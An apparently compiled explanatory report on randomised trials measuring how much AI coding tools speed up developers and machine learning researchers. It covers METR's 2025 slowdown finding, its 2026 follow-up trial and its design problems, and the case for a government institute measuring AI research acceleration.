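# Government-run trials of how much AI speeds up machine learning researchers

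## What an uplift trial measures and why a government might run one

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better or faster people work with an AI system than without it. Researchers took the design from medicine, where a randomised controlled trial compares patients who get a drug with patients who don't, and have since applied it to legal work, customer service, biology and programming. "Uplift" is the change in performance that access to the AI causes. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer because it implies improvement, while some trials find no gain or a loss.

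Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), now use their own models to help develop the next ones. If that makes their research much faster, dangerous capabilities could arrive sooner than regulators and safety researchers have planned for. A government institute could run an uplift trial on the labs' staff to try to find out how much AI speeds up their research.

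### Twenty tasks and a coin

Suppose a programmer has 20 tasks, a mix of bug fixes and small features. She tosses a coin for each task, and may use an AI coding assistant only if it lands heads. She records how long each task takes. The coin happens to land heads ten times, and the tasks with AI allowed take 82 minutes on average, against 100 minutes for the rest. The ten tasks without AI are the control arm. The estimated effect of allowing AI is the difference between the two averages, a reduction of 18 minutes, or 18%.

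The coin matters because without it she would choose which tasks to use AI for. Many programmers give the AI dull, well-specified jobs and keep the subtle ones for themselves, so the AI's tasks would have gone faster anyway. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people or tasks that enter one side of a comparison differ from those on the other. A coin toss is unrelated to a task's difficulty, so it divides hard and easy tasks roughly equally between the two sides, and the balance improves as the number of tasks grows. Comparisons between people have the same problem. A company may notice that its keenest AI users ship the most code, but perhaps its most productive people took up AI first. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about organisations: AI use and performance can rise together without a causal link,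 because of a reorganisation or because the adopters were more motivated.

Random assignment does not remove luck. If task times in each group have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 60 minutes, ten tasks per group give a very imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at the customary statistical standard, extends 2.1 × 60 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or about 56 minutes, either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 18 minutes saved, the interval runs from 74 minutes saved to 38 minutes lost. Halving its width takes four times as many tasks, and excluding zero would take about 170 tasks in total. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter standard for novel causal claims, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 20, which would raise the total to about 350. The best-known trial of this kind, reported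 in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), randomised 246 tasks and found that AI slowed the developers down.

A trial can also randomize by person instead of by task. Randomizing by task lets researchers compare each programmer with herself, which is a large advantage when some people work three times as fast as others. The drawback is that a trick she learns from the AI on one task may speed up a later task she does without it. Randomizing by person limits this problem, unless colleagues share what they learn, but it takes many more people. In the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the researchers who ran them, samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

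A trial also has to define "without AI". A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, so any measured gain is relative to some earlier tool. At a frontier lab, the control arm might work with no AI, with last year's model, or with whatever everyone used last month. The first comparison measures the total contribution of AI, and the other two measure only what the newest model adds. There is also no placebo, because programmers know whether they have the assistant, and their expectations may affect how they work. The result applies only to the model, people and tasks tested, at the time of the trial, and repeating the trial on the next model means recruiting people again.

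In the rest of this report, "uplift" means AI's effect on the person doing the work. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used the word differently, for studies of how much AI might help bad actors carry out harmful tasks. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that OpenAI has also used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

### From time change to speedup factor

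Trials report their results in two forms, and it is easy to mix them up. The time change is the percentage by which AI lengthens or shortens a task. The speedup factor is the time without AI divided by the time with it. If a task takes time T without AI and the time change is c, then it takes T × (1 + c) with AI, and T cancels in the division:

speedup factor = 1 / (1 + c)

| Time change | A 100-minute task now takes | Speedup factor |
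| --- | --- | --- |
| 19% longer (c = +0.19) | 119 minutes | 0.84x |
| none (c = 0) | 100 minutes | 1x |
| 18% shorter (c = −0.18) | 82 minutes | 1.22x |
| 50% shorter (c = −0.50) | 50 minutes | 2x |
| 90% shorter (c = −0.90) | 10 minutes | 10x |

A speedup factor below 1 means a slowdown. When the effect is large, a small change in the percentage of time saved makes a large change in the factor. Going from 80% shorter to 90% shorter doubles it from 5x to 10x. Averaging factors across tasks can also mislead. Suppose two tasks each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for one and doubles it for the other. The factors are 2x and 0.5x, which average 1.25x, but the total time rises from 120 minutes to 150, an overall factor of 0.8x.

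The sign of a result can also be confusing. A "speedup" of "−18%" probably means that tasks took 18% less time, although it reads like a slowdown. In contrast, a developer who took part in the 2025 trial reports on domenic.me that tasks took 19% longer with AI and gives the interval as roughly −40% to −2%, so in that case the minus sign means slower work. The only safe check is whether tasks took longer with AI or without it.

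### A faster task, a more valuable person, a faster lab

The coin-toss trial measures speed on a task, but people also often use "uplift" to mean the value that one person produces or the pace at which a whole lab's models improve.

The speedup on a task can overstate AI's value because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher uses an AI assistant to build a dashboard in 20 minutes that would have taken her eight hours by hand, a 24x speedup. Without AI she would not have built it, because it was worth only an hour of her time. She therefore gained 40 minutes, not seven hours and 40 minutes. Speedup can also understate AI's value, since it does not capture the benefit when AI lets her test an idea more thoroughly in the same time. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that completion time may be a poor stand-in for outcomes such as the quality of reasoning.

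A lab's overall pace of progress is even further from what an uplift trial measures. It is usually stated as a multiple of an earlier rate, and it depends on computing power and on how well many people's work fits together, so speeding up one person may not change it much. The press sometimes confuses these quantities. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) produce more than three days of "research output" for every day its human researchers work. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes it as 3.1 agent-workdays of *effort*, meaning the agents' total running time divided into eight-hour days. An eight-hour run counts the same whether it succeeds or fails. OpenAI adds that overall progress will probably not keep up with such measures.

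In the autumn of 2026, METR, the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems and ran the 2025 trial, examined Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's gain is not a company-wide acceleration.

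From the start, METR wanted its trial method to help estimate how far automation speeds up AI research. In the announcement quoted in *Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), it said it would keep using the method for this purpose. A trial can supply the first step of that estimate, but the remaining steps need other evidence.

### What fills a machine learning researcher's week

Machine learning researchers build systems that learn from data. Their work centers on training runs, computations that adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs and that can last minutes or months. A typical cycle starts with a hunch, for example that a change to the training recipe will produce a better model with the same computing power. The researcher decides whether the idea is worth a share of the lab's machines, writes the code, and launches a small run. She monitors it because hardware can fail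 and runs can go wrong partway through. She then checks whether any improvement is real or noise, and argues with colleagues about trying the change at full scale.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) tries to list the tasks that make up AI research and development. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is the database that economists use to split about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too vague to be useful here, so Epoch drew up a list of more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch criticises existing benchmarks because adjusting a small model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.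 The same criticism applies equally to a coding trial.

Writing code falls mostly in the "build" group. If it takes two days of a five-day week and AI halves that time, the week's work takes four days instead of five, so a 2x speedup in a coding trial becomes a 1.25x speedup for the week.

That arithmetic assumes AI doesn't help with the work of the other three days, which is no longer a safe assumption. In a second post under the same title, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded alone 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These are one lab's estimates of success, not of time saved, but they conflict with what researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected, which was that engineering would be easier to automate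 than coming up with ideas. The researchers may still be right about ideas, since OpenAI reported in its September post that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. But a trial made up only of programming tasks would leave out monitoring, one of the places where AI seems to help most. It would also miss the time lost to a badly chosen question, which can waste a month however fast the code gets written. A coding trial could therefore overstate or understate how much AI speeds up research, and its results alone would not show which.

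### Why a government would want its own figure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It tests leading models before their release and studies, among other topics, how well AI systems can do AI research. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department created from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

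Either might want an independent measurement because nearly every number so far has come from the companies concerned. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) makes the same point about AI and its risks in general, and notes that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to list its shares. A lab has an interest in a high figure for research speed, which impresses investors and helps sell coding tools to other firms, but also in a low one, which keeps it below thresholds that would oblige it to add safeguards and gives regulators less reason to step in. These interests don't mean that the published figures are wrong. OpenAI published some unflattering ones, including that over half of its agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to intervene, and it says labs should have to report such indicators publicly. But outsiders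 see only what each company chooses to release. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* largely leaves out Anthropic because it had published less detailed data than OpenAI. Even METR, which had access to internal data, had to let Anthropic redact parts of its report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying they protected commercially sensitive material and avoided showing rivals how to go faster.

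Policy debate already depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, a figure that is still missing. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined their case and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would accelerate AI capabilities. It still thought some preparation worthwhile.

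A state institute has advantages over a nonprofit in running such a trial. It can hold trade secrets under government security rules, and it sells no AI models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked this way before. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that it tested over 30 models in its first two years and shared the results mainly with government and the companies. It could plausibly publish a speedup factor while keeping the underlying tasks confidential. Its independence has limits, though. AISI describes its access to the labs as the product of close collaboration with them, several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its parent department also promotes the British technology industry. AISI's description of its research mentions no trial on a lab's staff.

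## The 2025 randomised trial in which experienced developers were slowed down

An institute that wanted to test a lab's staff would probably begin with the method METR used in early 2025, because METR randomised work that skilled people had already planned to do. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who help maintain large open-source projects, and randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of their 246 tasks. The tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still thought it had.

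### Real tasks, timed by the people doing them

METR recruited developers through professional networks, Reddit forums on Python and machine learning, and the contributor lists of popular GitHub projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years. The projects were ten years old on average, with more than 1.1 million lines of code, and included a Haskell compiler and scikit-learn, a machine learning library. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

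Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up any likely to take much more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. After that, the researchers tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The order matters because a developer who already knew that AI was not allowed for a task might have defined it more narrowly. The AI-allowed group ended up with 136 tasks and the control group with 110.

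On AI-allowed tasks, the developers could use any AI tool, or none. Most worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. The models were mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had recently released. On control tasks, the developers could use ordinary search engines but no generative AI. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which is a little weaker than the effect of using it. In the screen recordings that METR analysed, developers prompted no model in about one in six AI-allowed tasks.

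When a developer finished a change, another contributor usually reviewed it, and the developer then made any requested fixes. Developers reported their active working time before and after the review, excluding time spent waiting for a reviewer. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, the researchers used the average post-review time of the same group, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. They also tested two extreme assumptions by giving one group an hour of post-review work on these tasks and the other none, then reversing them. The estimated slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other.

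The trial relied on times the developers reported themselves. They misjudged how AI affected their speed, but noting that a job took 90 minutes is much easier than knowing how long it would have taken some other way. The researchers also checked the reports against the length of the screen recordings. On tasks with both, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the self-reports 24%.

### The regression behind the 19%

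The average task time was 34% longer with AI allowed than without it. Becker and colleagues did not use this as their main result because random assignment had by chance put harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. The developers' forecasts of time without AI averaged 116 minutes for those tasks and 106 for the rest. Adjusting for this difference, by dividing 1.34 by 116/106, reduces the slowdown to about 22%.

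Their main estimate makes this correction through a regression, a method that fits a formula to all the tasks at once:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task actually took. AI is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. F is the developer's forecast, made before the coin toss, of how long the task would take without AI. The constant α sets the baseline, δ describes how actual times grow with forecast times, and ε is whatever the forecast fails to predict. Take two tasks with the same forecast, one with AI and one without. The α and δ terms are identical for both and cancel, so the logs of their times differ on average by β. A difference of β between logs is a ratio of e^β between times, provided that ε behaves the same way in both groups. Hence:

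time change = e^β − 1

A 19% increase in completion time corresponds to a β of about 0.174. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of +2% to +39%, which corresponds to β values from 0.02 to 0.33 and implies a standard error (the typical sampling error of the estimate) of about 0.08 on β. As a speedup factor, the result is 0.84x, with a 95% interval of 0.72x to 0.98x.

Using the forecasts also makes the estimate more precise. Most of the variation in task times comes from some tasks being bigger than others, and the forecasts predict a good part of it. They can't bias the result, because the developers made them before anyone knew which tasks would allow AI. Three other versions of the regression, including one without forecasts, gave similar slowdowns.

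The interval starts at +2%, so it only narrowly excludes zero. It implies a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that if AI had no effect, a result this far from zero would occur about 3 times in 100. That meets the customary threshold of 0.05 but not the 0.005 threshold in *Principles and Guidelines*. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI did not give these developers a large speedup, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

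### Expected 24% faster, felt 20% faster, measured 19% slower

Before each task was randomised, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. At the end, METR asked each developer how much AI had changed their speed, with 2 meaning twice as fast and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Their answers, weighted by how many tasks each had completed, implied a 20% reduction in time. That is a speedup of 1.25x, but the measured factor was 0.84x, so they overestimated their speed with AI by about half.

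Outside experts made less accurate predictions than the developers. Thirty-four economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, predicted 38%. Both groups had detailed information about the trial's design and the projects, and Becker and colleagues offered them money for accurate predictions.

The developers' forecasts of how long a task would take correlated with the actual times at around 0.6, both with AI and without it. They were also roughly right about which tasks AI would help more with. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they had forecast the biggest savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank. But they were badly wrong about AI's overall effect, which is a reason for caution about company surveys that ask staff for the same kind of estimate.

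### Where the time may have gone

The slowdown is surprising because developers didn't have to use AI. If they had noticed it wasting their time, they would have stopped using it, and there would have been little or no slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations using screen recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between subsets of tasks. They judged 5 likely to have contributed, 10 unclear and 6 unlikely. The list is best read as informed guesses, since they warn against relying on any single comparison because a trial of this size can't reliably detect differences between subsets.

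Overconfidence is one of the five likely causes, and the other four partly depend on it, since AI could slow developers down only if they kept using it. AI's unreliability is perhaps the best documented cause. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw the result away and wrote the solution by hand. METR's labellers used the recordings to classify what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts.

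The remaining three likely causes concern the setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had little to add. It slowed them down more on tasks where they rated themselves experienced and on tasks they said they could do without looking anything up, although METR collected these ratings only for the later half of the tasks. Developers' reports were more positive about unfamiliar work. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes) thought that AI had saved three hours. The projects were also large and complicated, and several developers complained that AI made stray edits in unrelated places. Finally, maintainers know many things that aren't written down, such as that a strange-looking line must stay because older data depends on it. The AI lacked this knowledge, and it was hard to put into a prompt.

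AI may have slowed developers down by leading them to do more than the task required, but the evidence is unclear. Relative to the forecast size of the task, they wrote 47% more code when they could use AI. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), or AI may write longer code. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against larger tasks causing the slowdown. Developers may also have accepted slower work because it was more comfortable. Some found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended, which suggests they got some benefit from it.

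The evidence was clearest against the mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used nearly identical editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed. Developers sometimes abandon tasks they would rather do with AI, which could distort the comparison, but those who completed every task were still 21% slower with AI. Most of the models they used were also frontier models at the time.

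### Objections to the trial

Sixteen people is a small number to generalise from, although METR randomised tasks rather than developers, had 246 tasks, and found that 12 of the 16 developers were slower with AI. The published interval treats each task as a separate observation, which is defensible for judging whether AI slowed down these 16 people. An estimate for experienced maintainers in general should also include the uncertainty from sampling only 16 of them. When Becker and colleagues resampled developers as well as tasks, the interval became somewhat wider, and the published one was already close to including zero. They explicitly make no claim about software developers at large.

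The objection easiest to test was that the developers lacked practice with the tools. Although 93% had used AI chatbots, only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR gave them one introductory call with basic training, followed by occasional tips. If inexperience were the cause, the slowdown should shrink with practice. But dropping each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks barely changed the result, and developers who had used Cursor before the trial did no better than those who hadn't. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did seem to speed up by about 25%. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours. The two developers' results average to roughly no effect. These findings rule out the explanation that the developers lacked a skill people pick up in a few weeks. They are little evidence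 about the effect that hundreds of hours of practice might have, or about working habits that nobody in the trial tried.

METR paid the developers by the hour, which rewards slowness, but the rate was the same with and without AI. Hourly pay would therefore bias the comparison only if AI changed how much the developers dawdled. METR considered paying per completed task but decided against it, because developers might then have split up their tasks or lowered their standards.

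METR accepts the point about large, familiar projects, and says its results are consistent with AI giving large speedups on small new projects or in code the programmer doesn't know. This matters for AI research, which involves both kinds of work. METR would expect AI to speed up a researcher writing a new script to test an idea, but an engineer who has spent years on a lab's training software is closer to the developers in the trial.

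The objection that the trial included no machine learning researchers is only partly fair. METR sought out contributors to machine learning projects, and at least 40 of the 246 tasks came from machine learning libraries, including GPT-NeoX, which is used to train large language models. But maintaining a library is software work, and the tasks left out even design discussions and code review, as well as the other work researchers do. METR replies that it studied software development and makes no claim about anything else.

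### The earlier trials that found gains

Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies of AI coding tools, all of which report gains. Three were large or well-known randomised trials.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, in May and June 2022. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. They hired 95 freelancers to write a toy HTTP server, a short program that reads a web request and returns a response. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. Among those who finished, people with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and people without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). Only 35 of the 45 with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without it finished, so the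 comparison is no longer purely between random groups.

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of this literature, that number became the most repeated productivity figure in the field, and every later extension to a broader population produced a lower one.

One such extension took place at Google in the summer of 2024. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a logging service by editing code they had never seen. Half could use three of Google's internal AI features, and they averaged 96 minutes against 114 for the rest. After adjusting for seniority and daily coding hours, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 21%, but the confidence interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more, so the effect was not statistically significant in that analysis.

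*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) traded experimental control for scale. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave a random subset of their developers an AI coding assistant while everyone did their normal work. Across 4,867 developers, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%). The published version adds that results varied across the three companies.

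| Trial | People | Work | What counted | Result | Speedup factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One small new program | Time until 12 tests passed | 55.8% less time | 2.26x |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One set task in unfamiliar code | Time until all tests passed | 21% less time | 1.27x |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Normal work | Number of tasks completed | 26% more tasks | 1.26x |
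| Becker and colleagues | 16 project maintainers | 246 of their own tasks in familiar code | Working time, including fixes after review | 19% more time | 0.84x |

The conversion for the company trials assumes that hours worked and task size stayed the same. If they did, completing 26% more tasks means spending 21% less time on each, and the middle two results agree almost exactly.

### How the sign can flip

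The earlier gains are more likely due to the kind of work. Better tools can't explain them, since the largest gain came from the oldest tool. Many programmers have published solutions for a toy server, and AI models have probably seen many of them in training. Writing one also doesn't require fitting new code into an existing codebase.

Working in existing code does not seem to be enough to produce a slowdown. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students adding to an existing program took 34.9% less time with Copilot. The students, like Google's engineers, were working on code they didn't know well, while METR's developers differed in having years of familiarity with theirs. The evidence on general experience is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that less experienced programmers probably gained more, while at Google seniority made no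 detectable difference to the benefit from AI.

Familiarity does not explain the difference from the company trials, where developers were doing their everyday jobs. That difference may come from what the researchers counted. If a developer who normally submits one large change a day uses AI and submits the same work as two smaller ones, the count of completed tasks doubles but the amount of work stays the same. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly deciding which ones allowed AI. But its measure misses any extra jobs that developers take on only because AI makes them quick. A count of tasks would include those jobs, some of which are presumably worth doing.

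The trials also differed in when a task counted as finished. The freelancers and the Google engineers were done when automatic tests passed, while METR's developers had to meet the standards of a mature project, including documentation, house style and new tests for the change. Becker and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that AI agents working alone, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could often write the core of a change on some of the same projects but tended to leave out these other parts. A trial that stopped timing when the core worked might have found a speedup with the same people and tools.

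The freelancers estimated that Copilot made them 35% more productive on average, but the measured times imply that they worked more than twice as fast with it. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average estimate. People can overestimate or underestimate AI's effect, so applying a fixed discount to their reports won't correct them.

This explanation for why the trials found opposite effects is only a reasonable conjecture, because none of them changed one feature of the setting while holding the others constant. Giving maintainers and newcomers the same tasks, with the same standard for completion, would test much of it.

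The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools. Most of the work took place in February and March, when developers typically supervised a single assistant closely and it often failed. Becker and colleagues said at the time that more reliable models might soon speed up developers in the same setting. By February 2026, METR thought this had probably happened, but it had difficulty measuring the change because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

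## When developers refuse to work without AI, and trial designs that cope

METR began a second trial in August 2025, again randomly deciding whether developers could use AI on each of their own open-source tasks. METR (2026) described the results in February. The trial covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and younger than those in the first trial. By the second trial, many developers had started using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

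| Group | Time change with AI allowed | 95% interval | Speedup factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

The minus signs in the new results mean less time, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the newer models as speeding developers up.

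Both new intervals include zero, so neither group's gain is statistically distinguishable from no effect. The evidence that something changed between the trials is somewhat stronger. On the log scale of METR's regression, the returning developers' result is 0.37 below that of the original 16, with a standard error of about 0.16. If AI's effect had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large two or three times in 100. But this calculation treats the ten who came back as typical of the original 16, and they may not be, because they had to agree to do about half the study's tasks without AI.

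METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. It bases this largely on what participants said in conversation, and calls the trial's data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR's main problem was that a growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks they chose themselves. One said "my head's going to explode if I try to do too much" by hand, and compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Those who declined to take part were probably the ones who expected the most from AI, so the trial may have lost the developers with the largest gains.

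Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

The pay cut probably contributed. If the draw forbids AI on that 20-hour task, the developer works 18 extra hours, which cost $1,800 for someone who values an hour at $100. METR would pay $3,000 for the task at the old rate and $1,000 at the new one, so submitting it makes sense only at the old rate. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more than pay, but both changed between the trials, so nobody can separate their effects.

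Withholding tasks from a trial can make its estimate much too low. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI makes her 1.1 times as fast on 60 of them and 3 times as fast on the other 40. With AI, all 100 take 60/1.1 + 40/3 hours, or about 68, so the true speedup is 100/68, or about 1.47x. But if she withholds the 40, the trial randomizes only the remaining 60, and the estimated speedup is 1.1x. Recruiting more developers like her would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this bias.

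If she withholds only 10 of the 40 tasks, the error shrinks and the estimate rises to 1.39x. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld, so the loss was probably smaller than in the example. METR says that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It still treats its estimates as likely lower bounds, and worries that the missing developers are the most active AI users, who may matter most.

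This reasoning assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. The first trial gives some evidence that they can, since its developers were roughly right about where AI would help more.

The second trial's data point the same way. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger writing as TFD (2026) re-analysed METR's released results and found that tasks took about 6% less time with AI overall. Tasks took 12% less time when developers had forecast, before random assignment, that AI would save them at least an hour, compared with 5% for the rest. In a model that lets AI's effect vary by developer, the average reduction was 7%, and the developer whom AI helped most saved 25%.

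TFD then made a rough guess at the effect of the missing data. If half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and they resembled the ones that AI had helped most, AI would reduce task time by about 20%, a speedup factor of 1.25x. This guess could be too high or too low. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after finding that a higher cutoff gave a larger gap, and did not try to quantify the uncertainty. But a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without it has a speedup factor of 10x, far beyond anything TFD estimated, so the withheld tasks could be quite unlike the ones in the data, and no re-analysis can recover AI's effect on them.

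### When hours stop measuring work

Some developers also submitted tasks but didn't finish them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. One finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people mostly abandon the slowest tasks, the average time for completed no-AI tasks is too low, and the trial underestimates AI's benefit. Other participants said the finished work differed between the two arms, for example in the number of tests they wrote, so METR was not always comparing times for equivalent work.

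Agents created another problem because developers could do other work while the agents ran. A developer who starts agents on three tasks and finishes all of them in 90 minutes might report 90 minutes for each, and METR would record four and a half hours of work instead of one and a half. She might also report only the half hour that each task needed from her. Both answers are reasonable, but the first makes work with AI appear to take three times as long.

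Randomising each task separately also limits how much a developer can work in parallel, because she can hand agents only the tasks on which AI is allowed, about half of the total. Amy Deng of METR (2026) took 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff in January 2026 and had an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The person with the largest estimated time savings ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. This suggests that trials that time one task at a time could understate AI's effect, though it doesn't show that running more agents caused the savings, and Deng notes that the extra tasks may have been worth less. Deng recommends letting participants work on several tasks at once or giving them larger ones.

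METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks. Together, they led it to call the method "now unreliable" in its progress report.

### Fixing the tasks in advance

Some of METR's redesign plans replace the trial with records of AI use, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone. METR (2026) published a first survey in May. Other plans keep the trial but make it shorter and more intensive, possibly with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks, or randomise by developer.

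In a fixed-task trial, the organizers choose the tasks and randomly assign who may use AI, so participants can't withhold tasks they don't want to do without it. Supervision makes it harder to abandon a task or cheat. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit without penalty that they used AI and the organizers can exclude their data. People may still refuse to sign up, but a day without AI is easier to accept than months of doing half of one's work without it.

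The trial then estimates AI's effect on those tasks, and the estimate applies to ordinary work only if the tasks resemble it, which they often don't. Outsiders who are assigned a task don't have five years' knowledge of the codebase, and that knowledge may be why AI slowed down the developers in METR's first trial. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) objects that assigned tasks can't show whether developers get more done in their actual jobs.

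The choice of tasks can change the estimated speedup even when every measurement is accurate. In a note from May, METR (2026) distinguishes the tasks people would do without AI from those they choose once they have it. Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. She produces 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change a day without AI, and 4 of each with it.

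- Her old work would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, a speedup factor of 1.67x.
- Her new work would take 24 hours by hand instead of 8, a factor of 3x.
- If the value of her day is √(documents × code changes), it rises from 1.79 to 4, a factor of 2.24x.

Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the gain in value is at least the speedup on fixed tasks typical of work before AI and at most the speedup on tasks typical of work today. One assumption is that people know how much AI helps with each task, and METR notes that the order could reverse if they don't. METR's own trial used developers' current tasks, which would tend to overstate the gain in value, but the developers held some tasks back, which pulls the estimate down. The result is therefore not a reliable floor or ceiling for the gain in value.

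### The newest model against the previous one

Another way to avoid refusals is to let everyone use AI and randomise which model they get, which estimates how much the newer model adds over the older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot that did this with a fixed task. METR randomly gave participants either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, as much as possible. Each participant had eight hours of active human time.

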